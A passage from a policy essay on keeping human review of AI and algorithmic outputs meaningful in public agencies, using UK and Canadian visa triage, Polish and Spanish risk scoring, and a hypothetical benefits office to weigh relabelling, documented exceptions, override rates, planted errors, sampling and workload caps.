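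"Materially influencing" also appears to be a lower threshold than "a principal basis". A fraud score that changed the outcome only in close cases would influence those decisions, even if an official had other important reasons for each one.

The provider, usually the company that built the system rather than the agency using it, classifies the system. An agency that develops its own system counts as the provider. A provider that classifies a system as not high-risk must document why and register the system in an EU database before it goes on the market or into service. National authorities can request the documentation and reclassify the system, and a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules can face a fine. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed dropping the registration duty, but the 2026 amendments kept it.

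These arrangements give outsiders more power to challenge a classification than M-25-21 does, but registrations for policing, migration and border control go into a non-public part of the database. If a European border force used a tower like the American ones and its provider claimed the exemption, regulators could examine the claim, but local residents couldn't look it up. Since the high-risk rules don't apply yet, there are no European downgrades to compare with the American ones.

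## Does moving an output to a lower tier without review preserve oversight?

An agency can also downgrade one output at a time. Suppose a benefits office has to review every AI-drafted letter before sending it, unless the letter is labeled "informational". One letter tells a claimant that her housing supplement will probably stop next month. No reviewer is free, so a supervisor relabels the letter "informational" and the office sends it. The office's records show full compliance, although nobody has checked whether the letter is right.

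None of the six sets of rules compared earlier lets an agency lower an output's tier because its reviewers are busy. An agency could still allow this in an internal manual that outsiders never see.

One published rule on staff shortages lets work move up to senior staff but not down to junior staff. The UK Home Office lets junior staff grant straightforward visitor visas. Its guidance on sorting these applications, *Complexity application routing solution (visits) (CARS(V)) (accessible)* (2023), has senior staff take over the straightforward ones if there aren't enough junior staff. Junior staff may not decide the complex ones, even when there aren't enough senior staff.

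Home Office managers have nevertheless authorised exemptions from the usual checks on visa decisions because there were too few managers to do them, according to *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, a report by the independent inspectorate of borders and immigration (ICIBI). Some decisions got only a "light touch" review. This weakened the check, but at least the Home Office didn't relabel the decisions so that they no longer needed it.

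### The argument against relabelling

A staff shortage doesn't make the letter more accurate or the loss of a housing supplement less harmful. An AI system that gets one letter in ten wrong will do so on busy days as well. It may even make more errors on those days, because a change in benefit rules can both bring in extra claims and leave the system out of date.

The label also has little effect on what people do with the letter. The claimant may give notice on her flat. A caseworker who opens the file a month later may assume a colleague has already confirmed that the supplement is ending. The court in the SCHUFA case likewise looked at how lenders used the credit scores. Kupor calls the test for high-impact AI "functional, not formal".

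### The argument for releasing some outputs

The best defence of a downgrade is that an office short of reviewers cannot check every letter both promptly and thoroughly. If it holds every letter for a proper check, people who are owed money wait behind people getting appointment reminders. If it hurries every check, it spends time on reminders that it could have spent on refusals. Bartolucci and Vivo similarly conclude from their queueing model that a busy reviewer should pass low-risk drafts unchecked.

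The invented office with 400 letters a day and seven reviewers is a test case for this defence. On the same assumptions as before, the reviewers can give 350 of the letters a full six-minute check. The table compares what the office could do about the other 50, including hiring an eighth reviewer.

| Option | Wrong letters sent per day | Other cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hurry every check (5.25 minutes each) | 14.6 | None visible |
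| Release 50 arbitrary letters unreviewed | 16.6 | The 50 recipients get no protection |
| Release 50 letters with a validated 2% error rate | 14.0 | Testing the error rate |
| Hold 50 letters | 11.6 | The backlog grows by 50 a day |
| Hire an eighth reviewer | 13.3 | A salary |

Under the third option, reviewers spend six minutes on each of 350 letters and do not review the 50 low-risk ones. The 400 drafts contain 40 errors, 39 of them in the reviewed letters. A six-minute check misses about a third of errors, so about 13 of the 39 remain, plus the one in the unreviewed letters, for a total of about 14. This assumes that review catches the same share of errors in the harder letters as it did in the original mix.

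Choosing the right letters to release therefore leads to fewer errors than hurrying, but the difference is only about two-thirds of an error a day. That advantage disappears if the released letters have an error rate of about 4% instead of 2%. The second option in the table, relabelling whatever is still waiting when the reviewers run out of time, leads to the most errors.

The defence gets stronger if more of the work is low-risk. If the office had 100 letters with a 2% error rate, it could release those without review and spend seven minutes on each of the other 300. About 13.3 wrong letters would go out, the same as if the office had an eighth reviewer and reviewed every letter.

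#### When some errors do more harm

These totals count a wrong appointment time and a wrongly stopped benefit as one error each. Suppose the 50 low-risk letters are refusals, which are rarely wrong but do serious harm when they are. If an error in one of them does more than about twice the harm of an error elsewhere, hurrying every check does less total harm than releasing them unchecked. At ten times the harm, releasing them causes nearly 30% more total harm than hurrying, even though fewer wrong letters go out.

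The same reasoning can justify releasing letters that are often wrong. Even at the ordinary 10% error rate, releasing 50 letters unchecked is better than hurrying every check if a mistake in one of those letters does less than about 37% of the usual harm. An appointment reminder might qualify if the claimant can easily rebook. The office therefore needs to know both how common and how harmful the errors are, and it can't learn either from a label such as "informational".

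### Britain's red, amber and green visas

From 2015 to 2020, the Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications green, amber or red for risk. It was a database that added up scores for facts such as nationality, age, occupation and travel history, so it was much simpler than most current AI. An officer still decided every application, but the colour affected how much time and scrutiny each one got.

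David Bolt, then the chief inspector of borders and immigration, reported the daily targets for visitor visas in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017). In Croydon, an officer was expected to decide 75 green applications a day, 35 amber or 25 red. That allows about six minutes for a green application and 18 for a red one. Red and amber applications could also get extra checks, such as a call to the applicant's employer.

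Defenders of downgrades recommend spending more time on riskier applications. But managers had to review a decision only if an officer refused a green application or granted a red one. They didn't have to review granted green applications, which made up most of the total, so the required reviews would miss a visa that an officer wrongly granted because the application was green.

Bolt warned that the tool could become a "de facto decision-making tool", because officers might look for evidence that fitted the colour. In January and February 2017, Croydon's officers granted 96% of green visitor applications, 81% of amber and 49% of red. The high rate for green doesn't show that the tool was accurate, since the officers had seen the colour before deciding. But they granted almost half of the red applications, so they weren't simply following the colour.

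More worryingly, in 13 of the 40 Croydon grants that Bolt's team sampled in advance, the officer had pasted a standard explanation with no personal details into the case notes. It recorded that the application was green and low-risk and that the officer was satisfied with the evidence. Managers told the inspectors that the colours were only an indicator of risk, but appeared to rely on them when the inspectors disputed particular decisions.

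Home Office guidance also told officers not to keep copies of documents for green applications they granted. This saved time and reduced the amount of personal data on file, but made later checks much harder. For 81 of 409 decisions, across both centres and all types of case, the inspectors couldn't tell from the retained documents whether the decision was reasonable.

#### The cost of disagreeing with the colour

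Under later rules, an officer needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one that had raised no concerns in earlier checks. ICIBI quotes the reason given for the second rule: "Green cases should normally fall to be issued". A second opinion on a refusal protects the applicant, but the rule also meant that an officer with doubts about a green application had to find a manager before refusing it, and managers were scarce. In the summer of 2018, Croydon had eight managers to review the decisions of 45 staff, and they could do only light-touch reviews.

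Two campaign groups, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, challenged the tool in court in 2020. According to *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023), they argued that its use of nationality was unlawful race discrimination and that it contained feedback loops. If officers check one nationality more closely, they will probably find more problems, and a tool that learns of those problems may recommend even closer checks. The Home Office suspended the tool in August 2020.

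#### The replacement

The replacement sorts applications into "complex" and "non-complex", and can still take nationality into account where a minister has authorised this. Junior officers can grant non-complex applications but can't refuse any, so they have to pass doubtful ones to a senior officer. Managers are supposed to review 10% of the decisions in both groups every day, including those that agree with the label.

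Officers moved 529 of about 3,600 applications from a single day in November 2022, or about one in seven, from the non-complex group to the complex group. Of those they moved, 66% took more than 15 working days, compared with 7% of those that stayed. The moved applications also didn't count towards the junior officer's target of 40 to 50 decisions a day. An officer who moves an application because of a doubt therefore falls behind on the target and makes the applicant wait longer.

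The 10% review also depended on staffing. Neal found that managers did fewer reviews when many new officers started, which is when mistakes seem most likely. Managers had also relaxed a required check on some applicants of one nationality because, one said, the original rule "was making a lot of work". Officers now decided first and requested the check only if they wanted to grant the visa. A senior manager had approved this, although it went against the published policy. The change saved work, but it meant that officers refused applicants without a check that might have shown a suspicious document was genuine.

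The Home Office has since extended this kind of sorting to family visas (*Complexity application routing solution (family migration) (CARS(FM)) (accessible)*, 2025). A wrong refusal can keep a couple apart, so an error that would be tolerable in a holiday visa decision may not be tolerable here.

### Canada's visitor visas

Canada's system automates part of the decision itself. The immigration department, IRCC, started it in 2018 as a pilot for online applications from China. IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary* attributes the pilot to rising application volumes. The department then added applications from India, and in January 2022 it extended the system to the rest of the world.

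The table compares the tiers in the two countries.

| Tier | What software does | What officers do |
|---|---|---|
| UK to 2020, green | Assigns the colour | Decide the whole application, usually quickly |
| UK to 2020, amber or red | Assigns the colour | Decide the whole application, with more time and often extra checks |
| UK since 2020, non-complex | Sorts the application | A junior officer grants it or passes it up |
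| UK since 2020, complex | Sorts the application | A senior officer grants or refuses it |
| Canada, routine | Approves eligibility | Check admissibility and make the final decision |
| Canada, other | Sorts by complexity | Decide eligibility and admissibility, and make the final decision |

An application might count as routine because Canada has approved the applicant for a visit in the past ten years, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). IRCC (2022) said when it announced the expansion that the system can't recommend a refusal. It gives the same assurance about all its AI tools in its *Question Period Note*.

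This is a better kind of downgrade than relabelling a letter, because the software can decide only one step, and only in the applicant's favour, and an officer still opens every file. If the software can't approve an application, an officer makes the full decision, so the lack of an automatic approval adds to officers' work but doesn't itself cause a refusal. But the officer may assume that the approved part is correct. Applicants whom the software wrongly approves also have no reason to complain, so these errors will stay hidden unless someone checks a sample.

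Officials can make many unsupported favourable decisions even without software. A Home Office check of 47 decisions to grant asylum found that 37 didn't have enough evidence to support a decision, according to EIN, a British immigration law information service. This was one small exercise, and asylum is much harder to judge than a holiday visa, so the result is weak evidence of Canada's error rate. But it shows why an agency shouldn't assume that grants are safe to leave unchecked.

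The outside review published with IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* dates from 2018. That was before the Canadian government's directive on automated decisions took effect and before the department built its 2022 model for the rest of the world, so the review can't show how well that model sorts applications.

### When a downgrade keeps oversight

A downgrade can preserve oversight if the agency narrows what people may do with the output. The letter about the housing supplement could stay in the file as a note for a caseworker to check the claim. The office would have to prevent anyone from sending it or copying its conclusion into a decision. The claimant then couldn't act on an unchecked letter, and "informational" would be an accurate label. A disclaimer at the top of the letter wouldn't achieve this, because the claimant would still receive it and have to decide whether to believe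 it.

The agency should also write the rule for moving outputs to a lower tier before a shortage begins. A supervisor who chooses which letters get less review on a busy afternoon has a strong incentive to believe that the waiting letters are low-risk. The rule can still allow for busy days, for instance by letting appointment reminders go out after a one-minute check whenever more than 200 letters are waiting. Managers can test the rule while they have time and publish it.

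Croydon shows how staff under pressure can mislabel applications. Once staff marked an application "complex", it no longer counted towards the 15-day target. Bolt examined 88 applications that Croydon had marked "complex" for miscellaneous reasons in January 2017, and judged that staff had mislabelled 33 of them. Some of the delays came from IT faults or the Home Office's own unfinished checks. In Istanbul, which had few staffing problems, inspectors found one wrong label among 67. Bolt thought that Croydon's shortage of managers might explain the difference. Croydon's wrong labels hid delays rather than removing checks, but an office could misuse the label "informational" in the same way.

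Next, the agency has to measure the lower tier's error rate. If the invented office fully checked 400 supposedly low-risk letters and found eight errors, the true rate would probably be between 0.9% and 3.9%. The top of that range is just below the 4% at which releasing 50 such letters stops being worthwhile. The test would take about 40 hours, or eight days of one reviewer's checking time, and the office would have to repeat it after a significant change to the AI system or the benefit rules.

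After the downgrade, someone should keep checking a random sample, including outputs that nobody has questioned. If the office released 50 letters a day and checked 10% of them, it would take 80 working days to check another 400. That is better than no checking, but the office could take months to notice a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%. An office that can't spare reviewers for even this sample shouldn't downgrade the letters.

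Finally, reviewers have to be able to move an output back up to a higher tier. The UK's current system allows this, but an officer who passes an application up gets no credit for it towards the daily target, and the applicant waits longer. An agency could fix both problems by counting the application as completed work for the officer and letting it keep its original place in the queue. The agency would also need to keep the evidence, because a senior reviewer can't reconsider a case from a "green" rating alone.

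### Recording an exception instead

Sometimes an office has to release an output without the required review, even though the output doesn't belong in a lower tier. For example, a payment may be due that evening, and holding it might leave someone without food for the weekend. The office can then use a documented exception: it keeps the output in its original tier and records that the required review didn't happen before release. Like a waiver for a whole system, an exception keeps the requirement visible, but it covers only one output.

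For an unreviewed payment, the record might contain:

- **Reason:** no reviewer was free before the 5 p.m. payment run, and the claimant had no other income
- **Approver:** the duty manager, by name
- **Substitute check:** a caseworker compared the name, amount and bank details with the claim
- **Expiry date:** a reviewer must complete the full check by Thursday, before the next payment
- **Running count:** the ninth exception this month

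The expiry date is probably the most useful entry, because it means a skipped review still happens later. A late review can still correct the next payment, but it can't undo a letter that has already led someone to give up a flat. Documented exceptions are therefore much better suited to payments than to refusals or accusations.

Recording an exception doesn't by itself catch more errors. Suppose the invented office gave each exception a one-minute substitute check. That would leave less time for full checks, so exceptions would rise from 50 to 60 a day. About 16 wrong letters would go out each day, slightly fewer than if the office released 50 arbitrary letters unchecked, but more than if it hurried every review. Later full checks might correct some of these letters, but the office would need spare reviewers for those checks.

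Using exceptions lets managers see the shortage. If the office relabelled 50 letters a day, it could report that it had reviewed all 350 letters that needed review. With exceptions, it would have to report that about one letter in seven had gone out without a full review. Managers can show that figure to whoever sets the budget.

### How exceptions become routine

The duty manager probably discusses the first exception of the day properly. By the fiftieth, the manager is likely to paste in the same reason and approve it without looking, so someone else then needs to review the exceptions. New staff learn this shortcut as part of the job. Croydon's officers told Bolt that they had been trained to write a personal explanation for each visa but were instructed locally to use the standard text.

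The Home Office similarly lets visa officers decide applications when a document can't be verified. When an officer doubts a bank statement, a specialist team may ask the bank to confirm it. According to ICIBI's *An inspection of overstayers*, if the bank doesn't answer, the team sends a reminder after three days, waits another three, and records the document as "unable to verify". The officer then decides on the remaining evidence so that the application can meet its 15-day target.

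From January 2024 to June 2025, 36,263 checks on visitor visa documents got no response. The Home Office can't force a foreign bank to reply, and delaying every visa until one did would be unfair to applicants. At that volume, though, deciding without an answer is an ordinary part of the process. The team records the missing answer, but the procedure includes no substitute check. Neal was also concerned that the Home Office took only limited action when a late reply showed that someone had obtained a visa with a forged document.

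Expiry dates don't help much if managers keep extending them. ICIBI's *An inspection of administrative reviews* describes how Home Office managers signed off requests for more time on the inspectorate's recommendations "over months and years", until some could be abandoned. Those deadlines had nothing to do with AI, but the incentive is the same, because approving an extension takes a minute and hiring and training a reviewer takes months.

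An office could make this harder by limiting exceptions to, say, 2% of its letters each month. Beyond that limit, it would have to find more reviewers, have the AI system draft fewer letters, or propose a lower tier and test it. The hypothetical office sends about 8,000 letters a month, so its limit would be 160. At 50 exceptions a day, it would reach that on the fourth working day.

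## How can scarce review be kept real, and how would anyone know?

Documented exceptions show how many reviews an office skipped, but not whether the completed reviews caught anything. The easiest figure to collect on the completed reviews is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. It is a poor guide unless someone also knows how often the AI is wrong.

### How often officials overrule the system

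Poland's employment advisers could override the algorithm that profiled job seekers, but they almost never did. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in 2015 that advisers had changed the profile in 0.58% of cases.

The low rate doesn't mean that advisers trusted the algorithm. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% thought the system should change, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Panoptykon attributed the low rate partly to lack of time and fear of trouble with supervisors. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) similarly traces how advisers oversee the algorithm to their working conditions as well as to the technology.

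The override rate also leaves out some of the advisers' influence. Part of the score came from an interview in which the question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 set answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* finds that advisers had to use considerable discretion at this stage, with no legal rules to guide them. An adviser who expected a bad profile could choose a different answer without an override appearing in the statistics.

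Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will attack her again. An officer marks each of 35 indicators as present or absent. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels, which determines the woman's police protection. Officers can raise the level but can't lower it. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* both cite a 2014 study that found officers left the level unchanged in 95% of cases.

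Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, concludes that officers are delegating their judgement to the system. That may be right, but the 95% also includes every case where an officer thought the level was too high but could not lower it. The study also predates the form police have used since 2019. Eticas cites a later report that officers relied on the score more when the pandemic increased their workload, but gives no figures.

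The level also determines how soon police reassess a case, from within 72 hours for a woman at extreme risk to within 60 days for a woman at low risk. A score that is too low therefore delays the check that could correct it. Eticas reports that the designers set the boundaries between levels partly to match the resources available for protection. In 2021, about 87% of active cases were in the two lowest levels.

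Outcomes are more informative here than the 95% figure. A judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed with VioGén found that 55 of the women had been in the two lowest levels, which receive the least protection. Those levels hold nearly nine in ten active cases, so the risk of being killed seems to be several times higher in the upper levels, and the score does carry information. The review doesn't show how many of those 55 cases an officer could have recognised as dangerous. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the Spanish government hadn't released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused an outside audit of the algorithm.

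In the UK, the Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) recommends which case a caseworker should consider next and for what action. The caseworker accepts or rejects the recommendation. No rejection rate appears to be public. In a freedom of information dispute described in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office said it encouraged staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and set no targets for accepting or rejecting them.

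Rejecting a recommendation seems to take more immediate work than accepting it. Campaigners who have read the released user guides say that staff must explain a rejection in writing but needn't explain an acceptance. Accepting creates work later, since someone has to enter the action in the main casework system before it takes effect. But a caseworker with 50 recommendations on the screen may care more about the explanation they have to write now. The Home Office could require one line of reasons for either choice, though this would slow down every correct acceptance.

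In its first reply to the information request, the Home Office said it checks all IPIC data and rules once a year by taking random samples. This could reveal a faulty rule, but not whether caseworkers would notice one. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed with the ICO in August 2025, challenges the tool on data protection grounds. No decision appears to be public.

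### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Suppose an AI system errs in 5% of cases and its reviewers catch 60% of the errors without rejecting anything correct. They override only 3% of outputs, although they are doing fairly well. In general:

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the AI's error rate, d is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and f is the share of correct outputs that they override. An agency that knows only the override rate has one equation with three unknowns. The table shows three offices, each with 1,000 outputs and a 3% override rate.

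| Office | Wrong outputs | Overrides | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, fairly careful reviewers | 50 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Poor AI, inattentive reviewers | 200 | 30 | 30 | 170 |
| Good AI, reviewers who reject at random | 50 | 30 | 1 or 2 | 48 or 49 |

In the third office, reviewers also reject 28 or 29 correct outputs. A manager who saw only the 3% couldn't tell these offices apart. A target of, say, 10% wouldn't help, because reviewers could reach it by changing a few words in good letters.

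The trend in an office's override rate can still be useful. If the rate falls from 6% to 1% in the month when the office's caseload doubles, and nobody has changed the AI system, a manager should suspect that reviewers are hurrying.

### Measures that reveal more

The time a reviewer spends on each case is easy to record and can show when no proper review could have taken place. In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had signed off more than 300,000 payment refusals over two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna disputed the account of its process, but 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical file. A long review time is much weaker evidence that a proper review did take place, because a reviewer may leave a file open while answering email. Recording whether the reviewer opened the payslip or medical report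 also helps, though staff who know about this measure can open documents without reading them.

#### A blind second review

A second reviewer can check some of the same cases without knowing what the first one decided. If the second reviewer also doesn't see the AI's answer, comparing the two reviewers' decisions can show whether that answer is influencing the first reviewer.

Two independent reviews also make it possible to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors in a batch, the second finds 10, and 8 of the errors were found by both. The first reviewer caught 8 of the second's 10, which suggests a catch rate of 80%. If so, the batch contained about 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 errors. The two reviewers found 14 between them, so they missed about one.

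Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It underestimates the number of errors when some are obvious and others are nearly invisible, because both reviewers find the obvious ones. In the invented benefits office, checking 20 letters a day a second time, at six minutes each, would take two hours, and a senior official would need more time to settle disagreements. If the file is missing a document, two careful people will probably make the same mistake.

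#### Reversals on appeal

Appeals add nothing to the measurement budget, since the agency has to decide them anyway, but the people who appeal aren't a random sample. Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, shows how misleading appeal results can be. KFF, a health policy research group, found that the program's insurers refused 3.4 million requests for prior approval in 2022. Patients and doctors appealed about 10% of the refusals and won at least partly in 83% of those appeals.

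About 8% of refusals were wrong if every unappealed refusal was correct, and 83% were wrong if unappealed refusals were as bad as the appealed ones. A federal inspector general had earlier reviewed a random sample of refusals from one week in 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. The figures aren't exactly comparable, because the sample comes from a different year and appeals can succeed on new evidence, but 13% is probably a far better estimate of the ordinary error rate than 83%. Nothing can be learned from appeals about wrong approvals.

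#### Planted errors

Airport X-ray machines can insert an image of a weapon into the picture of a real passenger's bag. A message then tells the screener either that the weapon they flagged was a test or that they missed it. This method, called threat image projection, measures d, which the override rate can't.

In 2005, Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger studied whether airports could use these tests to rate individual screeners. They recommended combining results until there were enough for statistical analysis, and using a large, representative library of threats. Otherwise, one screener may look worse than another only because of harder test images.

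Governments publish few detection rates from working checkpoints. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover US testers had carried mock weapons or explosives past security in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, so they don't show how many of the failures happened at the X-ray screen. The planted test described earlier, which used screening mammograms with known cancers, measured reviewers more directly, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers.

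Peer reviewers of medical papers do something closer to checking a document. Sara Schroter and colleagues sent 607 of the *British Medical Journal*'s reviewers papers into which they had inserted nine major errors each. They reported in 2008 that reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third. Short training made only a slight difference. These reviewers were experts with no daily quota, so an agency shouldn't assume that competent officials will find most of the errors in a long report.

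Planted errors would let the invented office interpret its override rate. Suppose its reviewers correctly override 240 of 8,000 letters in a month, or 3%. Someone also plants errors in 50 extra letters, and the reviewers catch 30. At that 60% catch rate, the 240 real errors they found imply about 400 in total, so about 160 got through. Because 50 letters is a small test, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%, which would put the number that got through between about 90 and 290. That range is wide, but it is much more useful to a manager than the override rate alone.

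Checking the 50 planted letters takes reviewers five hours, and someone has to write them and make sure none reaches a claimant. The calculation also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Planted errors may be easier to find, especially if an official inserts wrong dates and the AI's real mistakes are misread regulations. Nobody can plant a kind of error they haven't thought of. And if tests are so frequent that reviewers expect them, the measured catch rate will be higher than the rate on days without tests, though the extra vigilance is also a benefit.

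### Using limited reviewer time

An office that can't hire has to decide which outputs get its reviewers' time.

#### Limit the AI's output

The simplest arrangement is to let the AI system draft a new letter only when a reviewer is free to check it. The Australian report's maximum load per reviewer works similarly.

The limit would leave another 50 claims waiting each day in the invented office with seven reviewers. It also doesn't address errors that reviewers miss even when they have enough time. If the limit is on the number of letters, the work can still grow when the drafts get longer.

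#### Check a random sample

An agency may be able to release some low-harm outputs without individual review if it has tested their error rate on a random sample and met the other conditions for a downgrade. If 1% of outputs were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An agency that finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For any sample with no errors, dividing three by the sample size gives the approximate limit. If the sample of 300 contains one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

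At six minutes each, 300 checks take 30 hours, or six days of one reviewer's checking time. The error-rate calculation assumes that whoever checks the sample finds every error. If they catch 60% of errors, a clean sample rules out only error rates above about 1.7%. Sample checks should therefore get more time than ordinary ones.

A clean sample can also miss serious errors that affect a small group. Suppose the AI misreads every foreign pension, and these make up one claim in 200. A random sample of 300 letters has a 22% chance of including none of them. The office can draw a separate sample of 300 from each group it worries about, which takes another 30 hours per group, but it has to identify the group first. Sampling also corrects only the letters in the sample. If the office releases 100,000 letters a year and 1% are wrong, a thousand people get a wrong letter.

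#### Match cases to reviewers

Reviewers have different strengths, and a computer can take these into account. "Learning to defer" means training a system to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. Early versions assumed a person was always available.

Jean Alves and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024). One model estimates the probability that a bank account application is fraudulent. A second estimates the probability that each analyst will get that application wrong, using past cases that each needed only one analyst's review. An optimiser then assigns a whole batch of applications at once, each to the software or to an analyst, to minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's limit.

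When the best reviewer can't take every file, it matters that files are assigned as a batch rather than one at a time. Suppose Ana catches 90% of income errors and 75% of housing errors, while Ben catches 80% and 40%. Each has time for one file, and there is one income file and one housing file, each with one error of that type. They catch 1.3 errors on average if Ana takes the income file, where she is strongest, but 1.55 if she takes the housing file.

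When Alves and colleagues tested the method with teams of nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with simpler ways of assigning cases. This is a useful gain without extra staff, but simulated analysts don't get tired or learn to dislike the cases they are sent. An agency would also need enough past cases with reliable answers to know what each reviewer is good at, and most review gates probably don't have enough.

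There is stronger evidence for a simpler version. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 100,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues had software score half of the women's mammograms for risk. The riskiest went to two radiologists, as is usual, and the rest went to one. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary double reading. They also saw the software's marks on suspicious areas, so the better detection can't all be due to how the mammograms were assigned. At least one radiologist still read every woman's mammograms, which is more cautious than releasing low-risk outputs unchecked.

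Any such method can miss errors that the AI makes with high confidence, because those outputs are left to the software or get the lightest check. If the office also sends reviewers a few cases at random, whatever their score, it has some chance of noticing these errors.

#### Ask for the human judgement first

A reviewer can record a provisional decision before seeing the AI's. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accept AI advice. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simply explaining the advice did. Participants least liked the designs that helped them most.

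Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues got a less encouraging result in a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. Committing first seems to make people more attached to their own answers, which helps only when those answers are better than the AI's.

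Answering first took the radiologists no extra time, but they had to read the X-ray anyway, whereas a caseworker who only checks drafts would have to start deciding claims. At half an hour per claim, deciding ten claims a day would take up all of one reviewer's checking time. The office could instead have reviewers answer first on a small sample of claims, as a measurement. If it recorded the first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer, it could count how often reviewers corrected a mistake after seeing the AI's answer and how often they abandoned a right decision. It would miss any error that the reviewer and the AI both made independently, and any mistake in the wording of the final letter, which doesn't exist yet when the reviewer decides.

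#### Use a second AI as a checker

A second AI system can read every draft and send only the doubtful ones to a person. Suppose 40 of the invented office's 400 daily letters contain errors, and the system flags 80% of those and 10% of the correct letters. Reviewers then get 68 letters a day instead of 400, and eight letters with errors go out unflagged.

It depends on the two systems making different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. If the checker in the invented office shares the misunderstanding behind half of the 40 errors, it will miss those 20 and a fifth of the other 20, so 24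 wrong letters will go out unflagged. The reviewers' workload will also fall, from 68 letters to 52.

Naito rejects using one AI to check another when a person answers for the result, because someone has to verify the checker, and a second AI checker would need verifying too. That seems too strict. An office can verify a checker by sampling the letters it passes, which takes far less time than reading them all. The office has to keep sampling, because a new version of either system can change which errors they share. It also helps to give the checker something the drafting system didn't have, such as the original payroll record, or to check the arithmetic with ordinary code.

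### Limiting the work without judging it

Choosing outputs for review by risk requires an AI or a person to judge them first. An AI's mistakes affect which outputs people see, while a person doing the judging uses up the time that choosing by risk was supposed to save. Naito's "Flow-by-Flow" proposal avoids this step by controlling how much work reaches reviewers, without assessing whether that work is correct, and people still review everything that reaches them.

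The first part is a score for how much work a submission will be, based only on things a computer can count. For a patent application, these include claims, pages and cited references. Each count is divided by the median for past applications in the field. Anything below the median counts as one, and the results are multiplied:

S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

Each x is a count divided by its median, and each w is a weight that the institution estimates from its own records of review time. If every weight is one, an application with the median number of claims and pages scores 1, and an application with twice as many of both scores 4. The formula multiplies these terms because examiners have to compare each claim with each reference.

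The next step is to cap reviewers' hours, for example at 100 a week for the whole team. Unfinished work waits until the following week. Because the cap applies to hours spent, it protects reviewers even if a submission takes much longer to review than its score suggested.

Ordinary submissions from verified people go straight into the queue, up to a limit per person. Heavier submissions, and any beyond the limit, must require the submitter to give up something that AI can't multiply. Naito's example is waiting in an office that checks identity, for two hours, or for sixteen if the score is eight times the threshold. He chose time over money because a fee large enough to deter a rich company would exclude most other people. He doesn't recommend the waiting itself, which would be hardest on disabled people and those who live far away, and says any fairer method with the same properties should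 replace it.

There is some evidence that a count can indicate how much work a review takes. A study of more than 200,000 European patent applications found that examination took longer when there were more claims. There is also evidence that people change the count when it affects them. After the European Patent Office introduced new fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection, and AI makes that kind of rewriting easy.

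In Naito's simulations, the full design kept work within capacity for a median of three years longer than adding reviewers alone, but that result depends on invented ranges for several inputs. If submitters learn to get around the score within about six years, the design does better than hiring alone in fewer than half of the runs. The limit on submissions per person is more reliable, because it never does worse than hiring alone when it takes no money away from hiring.

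A benefits office doesn't need to deter anyone, because its own AI system produces the outputs and the office can set it to draft fewer letters. Making a claimant wait because her case fills six pages would punish her for having complicated circumstances. The office would also have to review urgent payments first, which Naito allows for types of case defined in advance.

The cap on hours is the most useful part to borrow. The seven reviewers in the invented office have 175 checking hours a week, enough for 1,750 six-minute checks. If a new version of the AI writes longer letters that take seven minutes to check, reviewers would have to hurry to meet a limit of 1,750 letters. With a limit of 175 hours, they could spend the full seven minutes on each letter but would check only 1,500 a week. The office needs 2,000 letters a week, so the queue would grow by 500 a week instead of 250.

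Neither the score nor the cap detects errors. A two-line letter that wrongly stops someone's benefit would get the lowest possible score and would go out if the reviewer missed the mistake.
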